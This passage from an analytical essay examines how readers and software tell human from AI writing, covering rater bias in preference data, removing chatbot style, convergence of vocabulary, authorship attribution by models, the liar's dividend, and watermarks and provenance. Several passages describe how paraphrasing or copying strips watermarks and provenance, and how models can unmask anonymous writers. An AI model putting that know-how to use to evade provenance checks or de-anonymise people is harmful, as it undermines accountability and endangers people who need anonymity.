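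Recognising an AI answer doesn't always lead people to reject it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. People judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, but when asked which answer they would rather like or endorse, they chose the AI answer 60.4% of the time. Both questions appeared on the same screen, which may have affected the votes. However, a reminder about AI would more likely have lowered support for the AI answers than raised it, so the shared screen doesn't seem a good explanation for their success.

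The heuristic's effect may depend on the task. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap mainly wants a useful answer, while someone who reads a personal essay may care who wrote it. The results from question-and-answer sites probably apply more closely to the requests people send to chatbots, but preference data for creative writing could look quite different.

### Evidence from real training data

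There is very little direct evidence of an anti-AI penalty in the data developers use to train models. Zhu et al. and Haverals and Martin both suggest that the bias they found could affect training, but neither group trained a model to test this. Their participants also saw labels or compared AI text with human text, whereas most training comparisons involve two unlabelled AI answers.

The limited evidence suggests that training has made models sound more like AI. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their chatbot versions the same human-written openings and kept the continuations to similar lengths. The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chatbots' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Part of the gap arose because the chatbots received differently formatted requests. When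 the researchers gave three pairs of models identical requests, the chatbots' rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

If raters had strongly penalised this style and developers had trained on their choices, the gap would probably be smaller. That doesn't rule out a penalty, because chatbots also learn from sample answers that developers choose, and those may be the main source of the style. Raters may also have penalised a few notorious phrases while rewarding the overall polish. The models tested were open models of up to 32 billion parameters, several released in 2024, so the gap can't show how raters behave in late 2026.

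A company with recent preference data could test whether raters penalize answers that seem machine-made. It could select pairs in which both answers are equally correct and of similar length, score each answer with a good AI-text detector, and check whether the more AI-like one loses more than half the time. It could also ask some raters afterwards which answer seemed more machine-made, because detector scores alone wouldn't show what raters believed, and even experienced readers differ in what makes them suspicious.

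### Whether ratings reflect real preferences

Both distortions depend on raters having preferences that style could influence, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect a preference. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from research on opinion polls, where people often answer questions they have no view on. One rater in a public dataset gave the same chatbot greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

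That example is extreme, but inconsistency was common. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave two wordings of the same dangerous request scores of 100 and 0.

Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the inconsistent raters were systematically lenient, not just noisy. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could arise because someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

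Random choices would weaken every preference without favouring either style. If half of the raters chose at random, an accurate answer with a 1-point lead would win 62% of comparisons instead of 73%, and the reward model would learn a lead of only about 0.47. But raters without a real preference may choose by style instead. For example, someone who can't tell which of two legal answers is correct can still see which one is longer, has tidier headings or sounds like a chatbot. Style probably affects ratings most on the questions where raters are least able to judge accuracy.

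### Training the style away

Some researchers have tried to remove AI-like style from models. If readers distrust that style, removing it could help them judge a text by its content. But a model changed this way could become less accurate while sounding more trustworthy, so it is important to test whether the model stays accurate.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared language models' stories with human writing and listed the words and phrases that each model overused. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did. The researchers then trained Gemma to choose another word where a listed phrase would begin, while changing as little else as possible. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from its writing, depending on the length of the list.

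| Gemma 3 12B | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| After training with Antislop | 87.6–88.9% | 55.9–59.2% |
| After training with an older method | 84.7–86.4% | 54.1–57.1% |

The older method, direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected text without a separate reward model. It removed fewer phrases and reduced accuracy more, so how much accuracy a model loses when developers train away its AI-like style depends on the method they use. Exam questions are only a partial check, because a model can keep its score on them and still invent more details in an essay. Paech and colleagues also relied on AI judges to confirm that the writing hadn't got worse.

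Anand and colleagues reduced the AI-like style of chatbots without retraining them. For seven of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Their quality test covered fluency and relevance, not accuracy. According to an AI judge, the altered chatbots lost about 45% of the fluency and about a quarter of the relevance that training had added to the base models. Some of the style therefore seems tied to qualities readers want, such as a coherent answer to the question.

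Li and colleagues built a reward from expert writing. They had a model draft scoring guides, tested whether each guide scored a published section written by humans above a machine-written one, and kept revising the guides to widen the gap. The successful guides rewarded concision and leaving out material that belonged elsewhere in the paper. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to score well on these guides.

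In blind comparisons on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the retrained model to the original by 16 to 2, and on story continuations by 19 to 1. On Wikipedia articles, where factual content matters most, retraining raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. These tests measured the quality of the writing. The researchers know their own papers well and may have noticed serious errors, but their votes didn't record how many errors each section contained.

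This method comes close to building the AI-style heuristic into the reward, because it assumes that the human text should win. The researchers tried to prevent that by telling the model that revised the guides to look for real quality instead of "superficial tells". The guides scored high-quality human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's writing, but low-quality ones only 0.37 points above it. A guide that only detected human authorship would have given both about the same advantage. But in a further experiment, the researchers rewarded stories for matching human sentence lengths, punctuation and other countable features. This taught the model to write sentences more like human ones, but the quality score didn't change.

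### Blind voting and style control on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by similar comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, which Haverals and Martin describe as the most widely cited, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking.

Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a company they like, and it removes the kind of authorship label that swayed the readers of Queneau. Voters still know that both answers come from AI. They can also see the style, so some can probably recognise a particular model, and those who dislike chatbot prose can vote for whichever answer has less of it.

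Style control, which the site's operators described in August 2024, tries to remove the effect of style from the ranking. It adds measurable features, such as length and the amount of formatting, to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B + w × (x_A − x_B)))).

Here m is the strength of each model, x measures the style of its answer, and w is the number of points voters give for that style. The site estimates m and w together from the votes and ranks the models by m. If voters reward long answers, w is positive and the correction lowers models that win by being long. If they penalise a feature, w is negative and the correction helps models that use it.

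In the worked example, perfect style control would remove the 1.5-point penalty and restore the accurate model's 1-point lead. In practice, style control can adjust only for features it measures, and flattery, vagueness and a chatbot-like tone are much harder to count than bullet points. If it measured only length and formatting, and these accounted for a third of the penalty, 1 point would remain and the two models would tie.

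Style control can also overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the shorter one omits, but style control treats that extra length the same as padding. If accurate answers are nearly always longer, the votes don't contain enough information to separate voters' preference for accuracy from their preference for length.

Style control also doesn't check facts. If most voters believe a confident, well-written mistake, the adjusted ranking still credits the model that made it with higher quality. The correction also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a reward model on them will still teach it the voters' stylistic likes and dislikes.

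## What happens as human and machine writing converge

Machine writing becomes more like human writing when developers train the chatbot style out of their models. People are also writing more like chatbots, because they talk to them, edit with them and read their prose. As the two kinds of writing converge, style becomes weaker evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, at least for readers who judge by a few familiar signs.

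### How people pick up chatbot words and drop them again

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for chatbot vocabulary in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's answer. Their data now run to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words it doesn't favour into a comparison series that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from the comparison (plausible range 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13 of them.

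An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can adopt a chatbot's word without knowing where they got it, but it lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit survives.

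The rise in "delve" reversed around mid-2024, when it was becoming notorious as an AI word and OpenAI's newer models were starting to use it less. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below the comparison series on science and technology podcasts, and 35% below it in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. If people had only stopped seeing the word in chatbot answers, its use should have returned to about the old level. The fall below that level suggests that some speakers now avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than before.

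Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found a similar reversal in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall in about April 2024, soon after researchers had named such words as signs of AI. Others had blamed GPT-4o for the drop, but it came out only in May, so Geng and Trotta think authors were avoiding the words that had been named. But "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept rising, and "is" and "are" kept falling. These words are too ordinary to make a reader suspicious, so authors had little reason to change how they used them.

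In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their personal style but seldom removed even words commonly associated with AI. The paper suggests that they may not have known about the association, or that the words may not have felt foreign to them.

According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints on medRxiv with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, reaching 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The boilerplate sections of the same papers barely changed, which suggests that typesetting wasn't the cause. The paper warns against using the dash to judge a single author. If researchers' own habits haven't changed, about a third of the papers that now have an em dash would have had one anyway. The cue has also reversed, since AI text had fewer dashes than human text in the mostly older studies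 that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed.

### How writing assistants narrow the differences between authors

Whole styles can converge too. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one experiment, they had three now-old models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv papers from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed much the same, but the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50% across their datasets and models. Measured in standard deviations, the spread between authors shrank by about 11% to 29%.

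The evidence from published writing is less clear. Variance fell after ChatGPT's release among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts on arXiv. But *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that the decline on arXiv had started before the release. In local news, the amount of AI writing didn't predict later changes in variance. Assistants may have sped up a trend that journals, templates and grammar checkers had already begun.

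This kind of narrowing can leave human and machine writing as easy to tell apart as before. If a thousand authors use the same assistant, their texts will resemble one another but may still differ from those written without one. The distinction disappears only if unassisted writers move in the same direction, as the podcast speakers did for a while, or if the assistants' output becomes more like unassisted writing.

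### What convergence does to a cue

Suppose 30% of all texts are machine-made, and a phrase appears in 60% of machine texts and 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. Then some people adopt the phrase and developers train their models to use it less, until it appears in 40% of machine texts and 25% of human ones. The table shows the results for a reader who sees 1,000 texts and accuses the author of every one that contains the phrase.

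| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts accused, out of 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Human texts accused, out of 700 | 35 | 175 |
| Likelihood ratio | 12 | 1.6 |
| Chance that an accused text is machine-made | 84% | 41% |

The reader now wrongly accuses five times as many people and catches a third fewer machine-written texts. A reader who still feels 84% sure is wrong more than half the time.

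With a ratio of 1.6, the chance that a text containing the phrase is machine-written would return to 84% if machines' share of all texts grew to about 76%. But the phrase would then be nearly useless, because a reader who ignored it and judged every text machine-written would be right 76% of the time. The assumed 30% share is fairly realistic for the web today, since Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the words and word pieces in a filtered sample of web text from August 2026.

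Readers are slow to notice when a cue stops working because they rarely find out who wrote a text. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) proposes that people remember their correct guesses and overlook the times they were fooled, which would keep their confidence high. Researchers also have trouble updating the ratio, because they need recent writing that they know is human. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical 2026 model doesn't overuse "delve", but their comparison used texts from before ChatGPT. If people use the word less now, the ratio could be above 1 again.

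### How texts can look alike to readers and different to software

Desai and colleagues' tests are strong evidence that human and machine writing remain distinguishable. The best chatbots matched trained detectors. The models could often identify the author much more specifically, although they saw one text at a time and had no web access or list of possible authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or said who wrote them, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

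Software can distinguish machine text from human text when most readers can't, partly because it can combine many weak cues. Suppose a text has 500 independent features, each present in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones. Someone who judges by one feature is right 55% of the time, and someone who goes by the majority of five is right 59% of the time. A program that counts all 500 is right about 99% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a program can still find a reliable difference between texts that seem the same to a person.

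Many of these features are easy to overlook. In Desai and colleagues' study, the models' output described GPT models as tending to drop the comma before the last item in a list, Claude as putting spaces around its dashes, and Gemini as mixing straight and curly quotation marks. The slow changes that Geng and Trotta found in words such as "is" are also easy to miss. Because people avoid only the well-known signs, a style can lose the signs that readers recognize while keeping many that software can detect.

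The models used content as well as style, and named the reviewer far more often when a review cited the reviewer's own papers. In a test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 identified a co-author 76% of the time from the full text. When it was given only the title and abstract and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it still named a co-author 53% of the time, so a good part of its accuracy comes from associating researchers with their topics.

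Convergence also shows up in two of the results. In the first, Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of 81% of the texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, compared with 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones. Some of the polished texts had only about 2% of their words changed, so neither "human" nor "machine" is clearly the right label for them. In the second, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.01% of the older human texts but 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had classified as human. That is only about four articles, and AI may have written them. If people wrote them, false accusations are becoming more common even with an excellent detector.

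### Who can accuse, and who can answer

If readers can no longer tell whether a text is machine-made but software can, accusations will increasingly depend on software. This software is cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, and anyone can paste a single text into a chatbot. Relying on software could protect innocent writers from a teacher's hunch, because the best models wrongly flag human writing far less often than most people do.

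As human and machine writing converge, people accused of using AI will find the evidence harder to dispute. A student can defend the word "delve" to a teacher, but nobody can argue with hundreds of tiny differences in word frequency. Chatbots explain their verdicts, but an explanation that quotes a few passages may omit most of the differences between the texts. The tools also belong to a handful of companies. On Desai and colleagues' smaller test set, Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose, compared with 83% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights. A university that relies on a closed model can't inspect it, and the company that owns the model may replace it before an appeal is heard.

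The same skill threatens people who have reason to stay anonymous. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts helped only partly, lowering Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%.

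Being recognisable to models could also help someone accused of using AI. Models could identify the writer of only 1% to 4% of the public peer reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, so if a model confidently recognises an accused writer's prose, that is some evidence that the writer produced it. This defence could work for a famous novelist but not for a student who has never published anything. It would be imperfect even for the novelist, because models can imitate the people they recognise. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 166 Reddit users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments. For 45% of these users, it then attributed at least one of its imitations to the user it had imitated.

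### Two ways to misplace trust

A reader who judges truth by style can dismiss true content because it looks machine-made or believe false content because it looks human. When style is a weak guide to truth, rejecting more content only reduces the second error by increasing the first. Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts are true, and true and false posts are equally likely to sound like a chatbot. A reader who rejects the 300 most chatbot-like posts throws out 240 true ones and 60 false ones. Of the posts that remain, 20% are false, the same share as before.

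People can also reject a true claim after correctly judging that content is machine-made. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) examines an AI-made clip of the American vice president. It correctly calls the video fake, but also reports that Vance really had asked, at a summit, for "another chance". Anyone who concluded that he had never said it because the video was fake would have been wrong.

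People often judge suspicious content without thinking about AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a recording, posted in March 2024, that supposedly caught Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, ordering attacks on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. Most commenters distrusted the post, mainly because the story clashed with their politics, and only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Commenters who relied on their politics were right to distrust this recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one.

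### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that someone gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A politician has the same reason to say "that's a fake" whether or not the evidence is genuine, so the denial alone is little evidence that it is fake. The public can still believe the denial if they know that convincing fakes exist.

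In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched one of four real scandals over a politician's offensive remarks. Some then read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In one experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims raised support among opponents as well as supporters, and were more effective than an apology. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

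When the claims were made about a video, they raised support in only one of four comparisons, and they did not generally reduce trust in the media. However, Schiff and colleagues collected these data in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was rarer. The written denials called the story false and did not blame a chatbot, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how people would react if a politician said that a leaked email "sounds like ChatGPT". That claim might work better, since an email is much easier to forge than a news report from a known outlet.

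A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany saw genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician had been drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

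| Average on a seven-point scale | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim made people more doubtful of real footage. But the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. Some of the gap in leadership ratings therefore probably arose because confessing lowered them. This fits the study's analysis, in which belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. Most participants were students, and few would have known either politician, so the claim may have worked better than it would on voters at home. Trust in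 the media was about the same in both groups.

A vague claim may be harder to rebut than the specific ones in these experiments. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the French president accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery of riots in October 2026 without saying which images he meant. Some of the imagery may well have been fake, but fact-checkers can't test a claim about unspecified images, and people can apply it to any footage they dislike.

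Broad warnings about AI could have a similar effect. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by digital manipulation expert Hany Farid that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. A viewer who applied that figure to every video would find any denial plausible before looking at the evidence. The experiments have found no general loss of trust in the media, but each measured trust right after a single claim, so they could not have detected a slow decline.

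### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records and watermarks could replace style as evidence of origin. A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file. The best-known standard is C2PA. When a camera that supports the system takes a picture, it calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the file hasn't changed since. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change.

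A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a file loses its attached record. For *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), Lead Stories ran a popular clip through an OpenAI tool. The tool found a watermark called SynthID, which identified the video as made with OpenAI's software without the fact-checkers having to argue about whether the bear moved naturally.

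A visible notice is easier to lose. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) describes a clip of the philanthropist that appeared on Instagram with a notice that AI had made it. Twelve days later, someone posted it on X with the words "this isn't AI". The honest disclosure on Instagram didn't help people who saw only the copy on X.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose that 30% of videos are AI-made, that 60% of those carry a watermark the tool can read, and that real videos never trigger it. A video with the mark is certainly AI-made, but one without it still has about a 15% chance of being AI-made. A valid provenance record from a trusted camera, by contrast, is evidence that footage is genuine, but a missing one is weak evidence that it is fake, because most existing photographs have no record and a screenshot or an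 upload can remove one.

Signed records would weaken the liar's dividend for genuine recordings, since a politician who called a signed video fake would have to explain the signature. But they could also create a new excuse. If most newsrooms sign their footage, a politician may dismiss a bystander's video from an old phone because it has no signature, even though most honest bystanders' videos would also lack one.

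Text is harder to authenticate than video. Copying words into another program strips any attached record, and paraphrasing can remove a watermark. A signature can reliably show that a newspaper published an article or that an account sent a message, which gives readers someone to hold responsible. It can't show who wrote the text, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer and sign it.

Even content with a perfect record of origin could still be false. A camera can sign a real photograph that someone then posts with the wrong date and place. A pharmacist could type a note by hand, sign it and keep a complete record of the typing, and the note could still give a dangerous dose of paracetamol.
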